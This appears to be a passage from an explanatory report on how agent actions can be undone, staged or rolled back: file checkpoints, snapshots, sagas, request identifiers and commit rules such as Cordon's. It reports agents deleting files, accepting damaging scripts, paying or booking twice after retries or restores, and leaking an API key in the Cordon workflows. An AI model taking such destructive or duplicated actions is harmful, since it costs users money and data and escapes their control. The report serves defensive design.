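The premise that people are poor at answering frequent questions still holds when an agent acts for the user, and the study of paid testers supports it better than the 93% figure does. The premise that software can restore the earlier state still holds for files and databases that the harness can copy, but an email is as hard to take back when an agent sends it as when the user does. The premise that users will notice errors is much weaker for agents, so users will often need a list of changes or an automatic check.

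Undo can still be better than asking, because confirmations can also miss many wrong actions. In the invented example from the previous section, 1% of actions were wrong and each uncorrected error did $500 of harm. Suppose a confirmation catches only 13.6% of wrong actions, as in Anthropic's test. Asking then costs $4.82 per action on average, and undo is cheaper if users reverse more than about 4% of the wrong actions. If they reverse 39%, the share of silent defects that Dissanayake's participants fixed, undo costs $3.07, which is less than asking but about five times the $0.59 it cost when users reversed 90%. The 13.6% and 39% figures come from different tasks, so this is only an illustration.

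The calculation also leaves out the cost of checking. People who notice their own slips spend no extra time finding them, but an agent's user has to look for errors. Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. In the example, undo remains cheaper only if checking costs less than $1.75 per action. A $10 review of 200 tool calls adds five cents to each, though a user who reviews that many at once will probably catch fewer errors.

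## What can a file checkpoint restore?

A checkpoint can restore a file only if a program saved the file's contents before they changed. Coding agents now save these copies automatically, but they miss some of the changes a user would most want to reverse. For example, Claude Code's checkpoints don't cover deletions made by shell commands.

### Copying a file before the agent edits it

Claude Code's agent can change a file either by calling an editing tool, which is part of the harness, or by writing a command for the shell, the program that runs typed commands. The harness saves a copy of the original file only before an editing tool changes it. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, a manual page for its software development kit for building agents, lists three editing tools. Write creates or overwrites a file, Edit changes part of one, and NotebookEdit changes a notebook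 of code.

When the user rewinds to an earlier prompt, the harness restores the files that the editing tools have changed since then and deletes the files those tools have created.

Suppose the consultant asks Claude Code at 2:00 to correct the client's details, write a summary and tidy the folder. It makes three edits and then deletes "old". At 5:30 she rewinds to the 2:00 prompt.

| What the agent did | What the harness saved first | After the rewind |
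|---|---|---|
| Changed the client's name in report.txt | A copy of report.txt | The old version is back |
| Corrected a phone number in contacts.csv | A copy of contacts.csv | The old version is back |
| Created summary.txt | A record that the file is new | The file is gone |
| Ran `rm -r old` in the shell | Nothing | "old" is still missing |

The checkpoint misses a deletion made through the shell because the harness doesn't carry it out. When the agent calls an editing tool, the harness writes the file itself and can identify it beforehand. When the agent uses the shell, the harness passes on a command and waits for the output. It could recognise `rm` as a deletion, but the command `python3 tidy.py` doesn't show which files the script will remove.

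None of the three editing tools can delete a file, so an agent will normally use the shell to do it. This gap is serious because deletion was the harmful operation in 39% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues could classify.

A partial restoration may also mislead the consultant, who sees the report and the contact list return and may assume that everything else did too. If the agent had only deleted "old", the rewind menu wouldn't have offered to restore files, since Anthropic shows that option only when there are tracked changes to reverse. One of her notes might still come back if the agent had changed it with an editing tool earlier in the session, because the harness would then have a copy.

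### Recording the project in a hidden Git repository

Other products save versions of the project with Git, which keeps a project's history in a *repository*, usually a hidden folder inside the project. Each time someone saves a version, Git records the contents of every file it tracks, storing unchanged files only once. It can later list the differences between two versions or restore the files to either one. It skips new files that match a list called .gitignore, which programmers usually use to exclude files containing passwords, large data files, and anything their software can regenerate.

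Programmers choose when to save a version of their code, and dozens of automatic versions would clutter their history. Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon, and Bob, one from IBM, therefore save automatic versions to a second, hidden repository. Kiro's *Checkpointing* describes an experimental feature that records a version for each turn of the conversation and for tool calls within the turn. With Kiro, the consultant could restore her files to their state between her agent's second and third edits, whereas Claude Code would take them back to their state at a prompt.

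According to IBM's *Checkpoints*, Bob saves a version when a task begins and before it modifies files, but not before it runs a command. This may not matter much for the consultant, because the version from the start of the task should contain the text files in "old". Bob restores a version by copying all the files in the hidden repository back into the project, so her notes should come back no matter which program deleted them. Bob could not restore files created after the last saved version, such as a table that one command generated and the next deleted.

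It is less clear whether Kiro would recover the notes. Its documentation says that it restores deleted files, but also that it tracks only files modified during the session, and nobody had modified the notes before the agent deleted them. Kiro also handles new files differently. Its default restoration would leave summary.txt in place, while a "hard" restoration would delete it permanently.

Hidden repositories have other gaps. Bob leaves out whatever .gitignore excludes, along with media files, archives, databases, logs and files that hold passwords. If the consultant had kept her interviews as audio recordings, Bob would have no copy of them. Bob also turns checkpoints off and shows a notice when the project contains another Git repository.

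### What the products leave out

| | Claude Code | Kiro | IBM Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes by shell command | Not tracked | Not specified | No new checkpoint, but an earlier one may hold the files |
| Edits by the user or other programs | Normally not captured | Not specified | Not captured outside a task |
| How long the copies last | The 100 latest checkpoints in a session, for about 30 days by default | Until the session ends | Until the user deletes the task |

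The documentation for Claude Code and Bob is current, while Kiro's description was last updated in November 2025. Claude Code's 30-day period starts when the session last saved a copy, and the user can extend it. None of the three can restore a database on another company's server.

Claude Code also usually doesn't capture edits made by a *subagent*, a second agent that it starts to do part of a task, even though those edits go through the same editing tools. Anthropic advises users to reverse them with Git. Claude Code won't rewind a file that it reaches through a symbolic or hard link, which are two ways of making one stored file appear in several places, but it tells the user how many files it skipped.

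Anthropic recommends Git for permanent history. But the user's repository contains only the versions that somebody remembered to commit, and Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent can delete the repository folder too.

### Restoring the files, the conversation or both

The agent's memory of a session is mostly the conversation, which includes the prompts, its replies and the results of its tool calls. The harness sends the conversation back to the model at every step. Restoring the files doesn't change the conversation, so users may have to choose what to rewind. Claude Code can restore the files, the conversation or both. Bob can restore the files alone or both, Kiro always restores both, and the rewind function in Anthropic's development kit restores only the files.

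An undo command can itself need a confirmation if part of what it does is permanent. IBM Bob lets users restore files without confirming, but it asks for confirmation before also removing the messages sent after the checkpoint, because that removal can't be undone.

If the conversation and the files disagree, the agent may act on facts that are no longer true. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) gives an example from a small online shop, where the agent read a file that set the free-shipping threshold at 100. A change it didn't see then lowered the threshold to 50, and the agent still answered that an order of 60 didn't qualify. Restoring only the files creates the same problem. The consultant's agent would remember writing summary.txt and might tell her to send it to the client. If she restored only the conversation, the agent would forget its edits and might make some of them twice.

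In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 82 long engineering tasks. The agent could return to an earlier checkpoint when it was stuck, and it kept a short note on what it had already tried. The researchers then removed one part of the system at a time to measure how much each part mattered.

| What the agent got back | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no rewinding) | 62.2% |
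| Files, conversation and note | 87.8% |
| Files and note, but not the conversation | 65.9% |
| Files and conversation, but no note | 51.2% |
| Conversation and note, but not the files | 43.9% |

Restoring the conversation without the files was much worse than never rewinding, and restoring the files without the conversation was only slightly better. Even restoring both made things worse when the agent lost its note, perhaps because it repeated the same mistakes.

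These agents were rewinding to finish a task, which is harder than getting a file back. A user who only wants the old report can restore the files alone, but one who wants the agent to try again should probably restore both and explain in the next prompt what went wrong.

Rewinding is also risky if the agent has already acted outside the computer. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, warns that an agent may repeat a payment after a rewind unless the system keeps a separate record of the payment.

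### Snapshots that include shell changes

One of Zhuang and colleagues' tasks shows why an exact copy is useful. The agent ran a script with the wrong setting, which overwrote six image files that had been deliberately corrupted for testing. Without rewinding, the agent tried to recreate the files, but the new ones didn't match the originals and it failed the task. It succeeded when it could rewind and recover the originals. This was possible because the rewind system records changes throughout the project folder, not only those made with editing tools.

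A snapshot of the whole file system can restore more, because every program has to go through the file system, the part of the operating system that stores and retrieves files. The file system handles a deletion the same way whether it comes from an editing tool, `rm` or a Python script. Some file systems, such as ZFS and Btrfs, can take a snapshot without copying the disk. They use *copy-on-write*, which means that when a program changes a file, they write the new data in a different place and keep the old data for the snapshot.

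Agents often work in a *container*, which gives a group of programs its own isolated view of the files, or in a *virtual machine*, which imitates a whole computer. A snapshot of either can include the memory of running programs as well as the files. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes how E2B, a cloud service that runs agents in sandboxes, briefly pauses a sandbox, saves its memory and files, and then resumes it.

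Restoring files can leave them out of sync with a running program's memory, much as it can with the conversation. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *DeltaBox* that if only the files are restored, the program still has contents in memory that no longer exist on disk. A text editor that had the consultant's report open, for example, might save its own version over the restored one.

*Returning to Development States* (Graviet and Shah, 2026) describes a task in which an agent's progress depended on a database stored outside the project's repository. New agents took over at the halfway point. Those given a full snapshot of the machine finished the task in four of five attempts. Those given only the changes recorded in Git failed all five, as did agents that started from the beginning. The test was very small, the task was designed to need the database, and Graviet works for Daytona, which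 sells sandboxes.

In the main comparison, on five ordinary programming tasks, agents that started again from scratch succeeded in 17 of 25 attempts, while agents that continued from a snapshot succeeded in only 6. One reason was that a snapshot also preserves the earlier agent's mistakes, and the new agent often kept building on them. Someone still has to choose a snapshot taken before things went wrong.

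Agents can sometimes decide for themselves when to restore a checkpoint. YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed. They tested it with 11 routine-looking commands that secretly did damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. In eight cases, Claude Code noticed the damage and restored the previous snapshot. In the other three, it accepted the changes as part of the job. In one of those, a setup script replaced the project's configuration with default values, and the agent thought this was normal for an installation.

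### What snapshots cost

Dong and colleagues compared their own system, DeltaBox, with the sandboxes E2B and CubeSandbox. All three save files and memory. DeltaBox is faster mainly because it works inside a running machine and saves only what has changed, in the background while the language model is working.

| | Average time to save | Average time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| E2B | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
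| CubeSandbox | 0.84 s | 0.64 s |
| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |

Another method tested was to copy the project folder and rebuild the memory by rerunning all the earlier commands. A restoration took about 14 seconds, and copying files accounted for only 4% of that time.

If each save takes a second, an agent that makes 200 tool calls will spend over three minutes saving. In Dong's tests, saving and restoring took up 41.5% of the running time with E2B and 46.3% with CubeSandbox, while DeltaBox added 1–2%. The agents in these tests searched for solutions by trial and error and returned to an earlier state about 28 times per task. A person who rewinds once in an afternoon would hardly notice the difference between two milliseconds and half a second.

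In *Planarian*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested conditions closer to ordinary use. They saved the agent's files and running programs after each tool call and rolled back at the end. On nine system administration tasks, full container snapshots added 20% to the running time, while Planarian, which also saves only changes, added 1%. On 16 software building and configuration tasks, the figures were 59% and less than 3%. Both teams measured their own systems, but they agree that saving only the changes makes frequent snapshots practical.

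Saving only files can be very quick. *Aegis OS* (2026) reports that cloning a project of 1,000 files took 15.6 milliseconds on Btrfs, where the clone can share data with the original. It took 35.1 milliseconds on ext4, a common Linux file system that has to copy the data. The difference would probably grow with larger files.

ZFS and Btrfs need their own disk format, so many users would have to move their files first. YoloFS works on top of an existing disk. In Zhong's tests, it read and wrote large files at close to normal speed, within about 2%, and it didn't slow down as snapshots accumulated. OverlayFS, a standard Linux tool that can do some of the same things, failed after about 50 snapshots.

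How much storage snapshots need depends mostly on whether they include memory. Dong and colleagues found that a typical step changed about 0.005% of the file data but 12.2% of the memory. If a machine holds 1 GB of each and the agent takes 200 steps, saving everything at every step would take 400 GB. After one full copy, saving only the changes would take about 10 MB for the files and 24 GB for the memory.

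The consultant's notes are files, so she could have a snapshot after every tool call with very little overhead. Memory snapshots are more useful to someone whose agent has to continue from the restored state with its programs still running.

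## How can a multi-step task be rolled back when it touches several systems?

An agent that books a flight, a hotel and a train changes records at three companies, and a checkpoint on the user's computer can't restore any of them. If the train booking fails, the agent has to ask the other two companies to cancel. Cancelling may be good enough, but it seldom puts everything back as it was before the bookings.

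### How one database rolls back a change

A single database can roll back a multi-step change exactly by grouping the steps into a *transaction*, in which either all of them take effect or none do.

Suppose a bank moves $100 from account A, which holds $500, to account B, which holds $200. If the computer crashed after the first step, the $100 would vanish. To prevent this, the database keeps a log on disk and writes each change there before it alters the balance itself:

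1. Transaction 17 begins.
2. Account A: old value $500, new value $400.
3. Account B: old value $200, new value $300.
4. Transaction 17 commits.

After a crash, the database reads the log. If line 4 reached the disk, the database makes sure that both new balances are in place. If not, it restores any old balance that it had already overwritten. The database can also hide the half-finished transfer from other programs, so that nobody sees that A has lost the money before B has received it.

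### Why a hotel, an airline and a bank can't share a transaction

The hotel, the airline and the bank each have their own database and log, so a commit line in the hotel's log has no effect on the airline's.

Engineers can extend a transaction to several databases with a method called *two-phase commit*. A coordinating program first checks whether every database can commit. A database that confirms that it can must then be ready to commit or cancel, so it keeps the room or the seat reserved until the coordinator sends the decision. If the coordinator crashes before then, the reservation is stuck. Chang and Geng (2025) decided against two-phase commit for *SagaLLM*, a system for coordinating several agents, because of this risk and the extra communication it needs.

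Most companies wouldn't let a stranger's agent lock their records. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary web services and mail servers don't support two-phase commit. Many also lack a simpler alternative, in which the service places a hold that the customer later confirms or cancels. Software between the agent and the services can't add either feature.

Some researchers still use the word "transaction" for agents, but more loosely. Under the definition in *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026), a failed task's recoverable effects are rolled back or compensated. An email to a client isn't recoverable, so a "transaction" could fail after the email was sent and leave it in the client's inbox.

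### Sagas

In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a weaker substitute called the *saga*. A saga divides a long task into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and pairs each with a compensating step, C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ. Every T is a complete transaction in one system, so it takes effect at once and no company has to wait for the others. If the first *k* steps succeed and the next fails, the program runs Cₖ, Cₖ₋₁, …, C₁. It works backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

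Suppose the consultant has $2,000 in her account and asks an agent to book a trip to see a client. The prices in this example are invented.

| Step | What happens | Her balance |
|---|---|---|
| T₁: book the flight | She pays $600 | $1,400 |
| T₂: book the hotel | She pays $400 | $1,000 |
| T₃: book the train | The train is sold out | $1,000 |
| C₂: cancel the hotel | The hotel refunds $400 | $1,400 |
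| C₁: cancel the flight | The airline refunds $600 minus a $90 fee | $1,910 |

She ends up with no bookings and $90 less than she started with. A database rollback would have left her with $2,000. Her bank statement also shows two payments and two refunds, and the hotel may have turned another traveller away while it held her room. She would probably accept this, since the alternative is to pay for a trip she can't complete.

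The agent could have avoided the fee by booking the train first. If trains sell out one time in ten and the other bookings never fail, booking the train last costs her an average of $9 per trip and booking it first costs nothing. In general, it makes sense to start with the steps that are likely to fail and leave the ones that are expensive to cancel until the end.

Other people can see a saga's unfinished work, whereas a database can hide it. Between the flight booking (T₁) and its cancellation (C₁), the booking is real, and anyone with access to the traveler's calendar might see it and plan around it.

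### Adapting sagas to agents

Business software already uses sagas, but Chang and Geng note that these systems generally follow workflows fixed in advance. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so somebody has to work out the compensations during the task or attach them to the tools beforehand.

Researchers have given rollback little attention. *Always-On Agents*, whose literature search ran to June 2026, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory and related subjects. Some of the 27 describe systems that can only revert a fact in the agent's own memory. Others compensate for a half-finished task or undo an outside effect such as a payment, so undoing outside effects is rarer than the total suggests. The count is also rough, because in a check on part of the collection two coders agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that at least one of them had marked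 as having rollback. The 435 works include benchmarks, surveys and some older psychology, so the count doesn't show that 94% of agent products lack rollback. But the survey searched specifically for work on rollback, and 269 of the works dealt with retrieving stored information, so the imbalance between the two topics is probably real.

SagaLLM is one of the systems that do plan for failure. It first has language models draft an itinerary, which the user approves. It then turns the bookings into a saga and keeps three kinds of record outside the models' conversation:

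- the bookings themselves,
- a log of each operation, including the reasons for it and how to reverse it, and
- a graph of which bookings depend on which others.

When a step fails, SagaLLM follows the graph to find the bookings it has to cancel and then replans only that part of the trip. This could save the consultant the $90 it costs to cancel the flight if she can reach the client by bus.

Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on planning problems. In one, a family has to coordinate airport pickups and cooking for a 6 pm Thanksgiving dinner, and then one flight lands three hours late. Without SagaLLM, Claude 3.7 produced a new plan that left the oven unattended, allowed half an hour for an hour's drive and moved dinner to 6:30. GPT-o1 followed all the rules but added 30 minutes to a drive to allow for traffic. SagaLLM gives the checking to separate agents that each receive only a short list of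 facts and constraints, and the paper reports better planning as a result. But nobody in the Thanksgiving problem has to cancel a paid booking, so the test provides little evidence of how well the compensations work.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) argues against letting a language model plan the recovery, because the model may cancel things unnecessarily or, if it hallucinates, leave some effects in place. RAC instead keeps a log and runs the compensations with ordinary code. It finds the right compensation through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface agents use to call outside services. For example, the description of a booking tool can name the matching cancellation tool.

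### Restoring local files and a remote database together

Planarian, the snapshot system that Guo and colleagues built, also reverses changes to a remote database. An agent might correct customer records in the database and save a report about the corrections to the local machine. Restoring only the local files would remove the report but leave the corrections in place.

Planarian places a *proxy*, a program that passes on requests, between the agent and the database. When the agent issues a command that changes data, the proxy does three things in one database transaction:

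1. It copies the rows that the command is about to change.
2. It runs the command.
3. It records which rows the command affected.

Because these steps form a transaction, the change can't go through without the copy. The proxy then adds the reversal to a log. Each snapshot of the local machine records the current position in the sequence of requests. To roll back to a snapshot, Planarian works backwards through the log to that snapshot's position, writing the old rows back and deleting new ones, and then restores the local files and programs.

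This is closer to a true rollback than a refund is, but like restoring a file, it can erase a colleague's later corrections to the same data. The prototype handles only database commands, so a hotel would need its own rules for reversing each kind of request. Planarian rejects requests it can't compensate, which is safe but would stop an agent from sending any email through the proxy.

In Guo's tests, Planarian's overhead stayed at 3% or less even when the agent changed a remote database and Planarian had to recover both sides. An agent that used Planarian to retry parts of a Mario game scored 15 times as high as one that couldn't retry. The game result is evidence that retrying helps, but it has little bearing on undoing changes at another company.

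Planarian adds a note about the restored state and what happened last time, instead of rewinding the agent's conversation. This fits with Zhuang and colleagues' finding that agents without such a note did worse after rewinding than agents that never rewound. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, suggest a reason. They had Claude analyse 95 failed runs and judge whether restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough. Claude judged that it would have been enough in 35 runs, and that in 56 the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

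### Deciding when an effect is final

In a saga, every step is real as soon as it runs. Atomix, the system by Mohammadi and colleagues, treats actions differently according to whether it can reverse them. In a booking task, it reserves the flight, hotel and car at once, because it can cancel them. It holds back the confirmation email, which nobody can unsend, until the whole task is ready to become final. (Holding actions back has uses and costs of its own, which the next section takes up.)

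Atomix also has to work out when "ready" is, which is difficult if several agents work at the same time. It numbers pieces of work in order and groups the actions that belong together into a transaction. For each transaction it notes every *resource*, such as a reservation or a file, that the agent has read or may change. The transaction becomes final only after it passes these checks:

1. **It is complete.** Every tool call in the transaction has finished, and Atomix refuses any additions from then on.
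2. **Earlier work is finished.** Each resource has a marker, called its *frontier*. The frontier moves up to a number only when all lower-numbered work on that resource has either become final or been cancelled. If the transaction has number *e*, the frontier of every resource it touches must be at least *e*.
3. **Its information is current.** Nobody has changed a resource since the transaction read it.
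4. **It passes any extra test that the developer has added.**

Suppose one agent is moving the consultant's hotel reservation from Monday to Tuesday in transaction 7. In transaction 8, a second agent reads the reservation while it is still for Monday and prepares an email to the client. The second agent finishes first, but the reservation's frontier is still at 7, so the email has to wait. When the first agent finishes, the frontier moves to 8. Atomix then detects that the reservation has changed since the second agent read it, discards the email, and restarts transaction 8 with the new date.

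Without the second check, the client would have received the wrong day. But the checks in Atomix don't show whether the booking is a good one. If the consultant wanted Wednesday all along, the email will still go out unless the developer's own test catches the mistake.

Mohammadi and colleagues compared Atomix with their own simplified implementations of other methods. An agent running on GPT-4.1 handled 30 customer-service tasks for a simulated online shop while the researchers made tool calls fail at random. A task counted as successful only if it left no duplicate or unfinished effects. In a separate test, the researchers counted how many emails went out from tasks that should have been abandoned before sending them.

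| | Tasks completed, 10% failure rate | Tasks completed, 30% failure rate | Unwanted emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 73% | 57% | 0 |
| Restore a checkpoint and try again | 63% | 53% | 200 |
| Saga | 37% | 7% | 400 |
| No protection | 27% | 0% | 500 |

Atomix completed about as many tasks as restoring a checkpoint did, and the difference of one task in 30 could easily be chance. Sagas scored very poorly, but the comparison may be unfair to them, because a saga that cancels everything after a failure has done its job even though the customer's task remains undone. The failure rates were also far higher than most services would have. When failures came in clusters, at an overall rate of about 12%, the unprotected agent completed 60% of its tasks and Atomix completed 67%.

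The email results are clearer. A saga can't take back an email, and an agent that restores a checkpoint and tries again may send a second one. Atomix and two other methods hold emails back, and all three sent none of the 500. The other two need more code for each tool.

The frontiers matter when agents compete for the same records. In 100 runs with four agents, Atomix allowed no conflicting changes, while unprotected agents made about five per run. Locking the records for the whole task also prevented conflicts, but made the agents wait.

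All this depends on a developer describing each tool correctly. When the researchers labelled the email tool as reversible, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 unwanted emails. When they described the affected resources too narrowly, it let through 66 conflicts in 200 trials.

### When the compensation fails

A compensating action can also fail. For example, an airline's website may be down when the agent tries to cancel a flight. The agent can keep trying, but if the free cancellation period ends that evening, cancelling may cost more the next day.

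Some actions can't be compensated, or nobody has written the compensation. Planarian blocks such an action, while Atomix may take it and, if the task later fails, report the leftover effect to a person. Blocking is safer, but it prevents useful work that would nearly always have succeeded.

The agent may also lack permission to undo a step. A company might let an agent make bookings but require a manager to cancel them, or the agent's access might expire halfway through the task. In *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) check permission separately for each compensation. They also block a compensation while a later step still depends on the original action. If the agent has booked a non-refundable tour that starts at the hotel, it shouldn't cancel the hotel just because that cancellation is next on the list.

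Even a system that holds back irreversible actions can leave a task half finished if the task includes two of them. Suppose a task ends with a bank transfer that the bank won't recall and an email announcing it. Atomix has to release one before the other. If the transfer goes through but the mail server rejects the email, Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records what went out and what didn't. Mohammadi and colleagues accept that no system of this kind can do better unless the bank and the mail server cooperate.

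### When nobody knows whether a request ran

The agent sends the hotel a booking request and gets no reply for a minute. Zhu and colleagues distinguish three possibilities. The request may have failed, the reply may have been lost after the hotel made the booking, or the request may still be on its way.

If the agent tries again, the consultant may get two rooms. If it gives up, she may have no room, or one she doesn't know about. Cancelling is no safer, because the hotel may report that there is nothing to cancel and then process the original request a moment later.

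The agent can look up her bookings, but an empty list doesn't prove that the request failed, because the request may still be waiting or the list may be slow to update. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) concludes that better reasoning by the model can't solve this. If a request is still on its way and the service can't recognise a repeat, the most the model can do is stop and report that it isn't sure.

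The usual solution is a *request identifier*, a unique code that the agent's software attaches to the request. The hotel stores the code with the booking. If a second request arrives with the same code, the hotel doesn't make another booking and can return the first result. The agent can therefore safely retry without knowing what happened the first time.

This works only if the hotel supports it, and services may delete the codes after a while. The agent also has to send the same code when it retries. Conventional software can do this easily because it resends the saved request. But Wang and colleagues note that an agent's model may reword the request slightly, so a code calculated from the first version may not match one calculated from the second. It is safer for the harness to create and save the code before sending anything.

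*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* tested this with Limbo, a set of six simulated services that can fail in controlled ways. *RetryBench* (2026), a related study, summarises what happened when a request seemed to have failed but took effect later. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol duplicated the action in 65% of such cases, and one running on the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in 25%, which is still far too many for payments. Both agents could have waited or asked for help instead. None of the 432 repeated requests that reused the original identifier caused a duplicate.

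When identifiers aren't available, an agent has to choose between checking, waiting, retrying, cancelling, continuing with other work and asking a person. Zhu and colleagues built a planner that recommends the next action and tested it with two language models. The models provably finished 30 of 58 tasks with the planner's advice and 9 of 58 when they received only the evidence. Other software blocked unsafe actions in both conditions.

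However, the planner had the large advantage of knowing every way the simulated services might respond and how long each response might take, which a real agent wouldn't know. In a separate test without language models, it finished 28 of 37 cases, and so did three simpler sets of rules, so a fixed procedure of checking, waiting and retrying with the same identifier may be enough.

### Paying twice after a restore

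Restoring a checkpoint can cause the same problem even when every reply arrives. Suppose the consultant's harness saves a checkpoint at 2:00. At 2:05 her agent pays a translator $300, and at 2:10 it damages a file. She restores both the files and the conversation to 2:00 and tells the agent to continue. This repairs the file but also erases the record of the payment, which was in the conversation. The invoice now looks unpaid, so the agent pays another $300.

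A request identifier won't necessarily prevent a duplicate payment. The restored agent has no record of the first payment, so it may well create a new identifier, and the bank will then treat the request as a new payment.

The harness therefore needs a record of released effects that survives a restore. *ACRFence* (2026) describes a system that logs each irreversible tool call and compares new calls with the log after a restore. If the agent tries to pay the translator again, the system returns the bank's earlier reply without sending anything, so the agent can continue as if it had just paid. If the new call differs in a way that matters, such as the amount or the recipient, the system blocks it and shows the earlier payment. The call can then go ahead only as an explicitly separate attempt.

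ACRFence uses a language model for the comparison because two requests for the same payment may have different timestamps or reference numbers. This saves developers from writing rules for every tool, but the model could miss a match or find a false one. If it misses a match, the system blocks the repeat as a different payment, and the translator gets $600 only if the call then goes ahead as a separate attempt. If the consultant owes the translator another $300 for a second job, the system might mistake the new payment for a repeat and tell the agent that the new payment has gone through.

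## What is gained by holding an agent's changes before they take effect?

When an agent's changes are staged, a person can discard them before they affect anyone else. Sagas and request identifiers, by contrast, deal with actions that have already reached another company. Staging is a middle course between confirmation and undo, since the agent can work freely and a person still decides before anything takes effect. The drawback is that nothing happens in the outside world until the changes are committed, including things the agent may need to continue.

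### Four ways to hold a change

Programmers already do much of their work on branches. An agent can change anything on its own branch, and the main version of the code stays the same until someone *merges* the branch into it. According to the code-hosting service GitHub, its Copilot cloud agent normally works on a new branch and can upload changes only there. The agent then opens a *pull request*, a proposal to merge the branch that shows what has changed. It can't approve or merge the proposal itself, so a person has to.

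A *database branch* lets an agent try out changes to data before they take effect. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a separate version of a database that shares unchanged data with the original. In one of the paper's examples, an agent sorts a shop's customers into loyalty tiers. Its first attempt puts almost everyone in the lowest tier, so it abandons that branch and tries different thresholds on another. The real customer records don't change until an attempt passes its tests. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that at Neon, a database company, agents created 20 times as many branches as humans and performed 50 times as many rollbacks.

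Getting the approved result back into the real database can be hard. Of the products Ang and colleagues compared, only Dolt fully supports both listing the differences between branches and merging them. Neon does neither, so its users would have to repeat the approved changes on the original database. But Dolt's reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated, while Neon's stayed fast.

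An *outbox* holds messages and other requests to outside systems. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes one for agents that run automatically on a code project. The agent can only read, so to post a comment it writes a request, and a separate program with the necessary permission posts it after the agent has finished. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) adds that the company wanted these agents to have no access to secrets such as access keys, which also makes it harder for them to bypass the outbox.

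The simplest form is a timed delay, such as Gmail's "Undo Send", which Leggett (2009) announced in *New in Labs*. Gmail held each message for five seconds, and clicking "Undo" during that time cancelled it before it left Google. Leggett explained that the feature can't pull back an email that has already gone. Levine (2023), in *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*, lists the current choices as 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds. Matuschak, in *Prefer undo to confirmation steps*, gives the feature as an example of undo, and it looks like one to the user, although it only postpones sending.

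Unlike the other forms, a timed delay also lets a change take effect if nobody does anything. Gmail sends the message even if the user's browser crashes during the five seconds, whereas a pull request that everyone ignores never takes effect. Gmail's delay suits people who have just pressed "Send" and are still looking at the screen. An agent's user may be in a meeting, so a delay of a few seconds would give little protection. It would need to be long enough for someone to notice the error.

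### Cordon's commit rule

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines a staged copy of the files with an outbox and checks both together before anything takes effect. In the paper's main example, an agent investigates an outage. It reads logs that contain an API key, summarises them, writes a note on how to fix the problem and prepares a Slack message to the team. Each step is reasonable, and a person confirming them one at a time might well approve them all. But if the key ends up in the summary, the message will leak it.

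Cordon sits between the agent and its tools. It stages file changes in a shadow copy, much as YoloFS does, and puts messages in the outbox. It also records which earlier results the agent used to produce each new one, in this case from the log to the summary to the message. Cordon can therefore treat the message as derived from a secret even if the agent has reworded the secret.

When the task is ready, Cordon applies this rule to the whole transaction, *T*:

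**commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)**

The symbol ∧ means "and". The arrow means that a commit requires all three conditions:

- **valid(T, Cₜ)**: the transaction complies with *Cₜ*, which consists of the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy at time *t*.
- **staged(E)**: the external effects, *E*, are all still in the outbox.
- **recoverable(W, D)**: Cordon can still reverse the local writes, *W*, and deletions, *D*.

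The *t* matters because an agent that started with sufficient authority at 2:00 may no longer have it at 5:30 if the user has changed her mind or withdrawn a permission.

In the outage example, if the Slack channel isn't authorised to receive the secret, the transaction is invalid, and Cordon discards the shadow copy and cancels the message. If the transaction is valid, Cordon moves the file changes into the real folder and releases the message. Cordon holds any action that needs a person's approval until the person responds.

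Once a message has been sent, Cordon can only record it so that a later action can compensate for it. After a crash, Cordon doesn't resend a message that may already have gone out unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed. It also can't stage effects that it can't observe. If a plug-in doesn't describe its effects, Cordon either rejects the call or records that the action was outside its control.

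### How well Cordon worked

Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows that each led to a harmful action, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files at once. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Imitations of existing defences, including sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14, detected five only afterwards and missed 26. Cordon intercepted all 45 before the commit.

The researchers designed the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon's rules cover, so the perfect score is less impressive than it looks. None of the 45 workflows was harmless, so the test can't show how often Cordon would block harmless work. On parts of two standard benchmarks with ordinary tasks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it (90.0% with and 87.5% without on one, and 100% in both cases on the other). But the paper reports only success rates for these tasks, not how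 often Cordon asked for approval.

It does give that number for the 45 risky workflows, which the researchers ran under three fixed policies for answering Cordon's requests:

| | Average time per task | Approval requests | Tokens used by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Cordon | 25.6 s | 0 | 1.89 million |
| Cordon, approve | 31.4 s | 45 | 1.36 million |
| Cordon, reject | 23.6 s | 36 | 1.42 million |
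| Cordon, mixed | 31.1 s | 40 | 1.45 million |

Rejecting the agent's changes was faster than running without protection because it cut harmful runs short, which wouldn't happen in ordinary work. Cordon's own processing time is a better guide to the overhead. It took up 22–23% of the running time, not counting the wait for approval.

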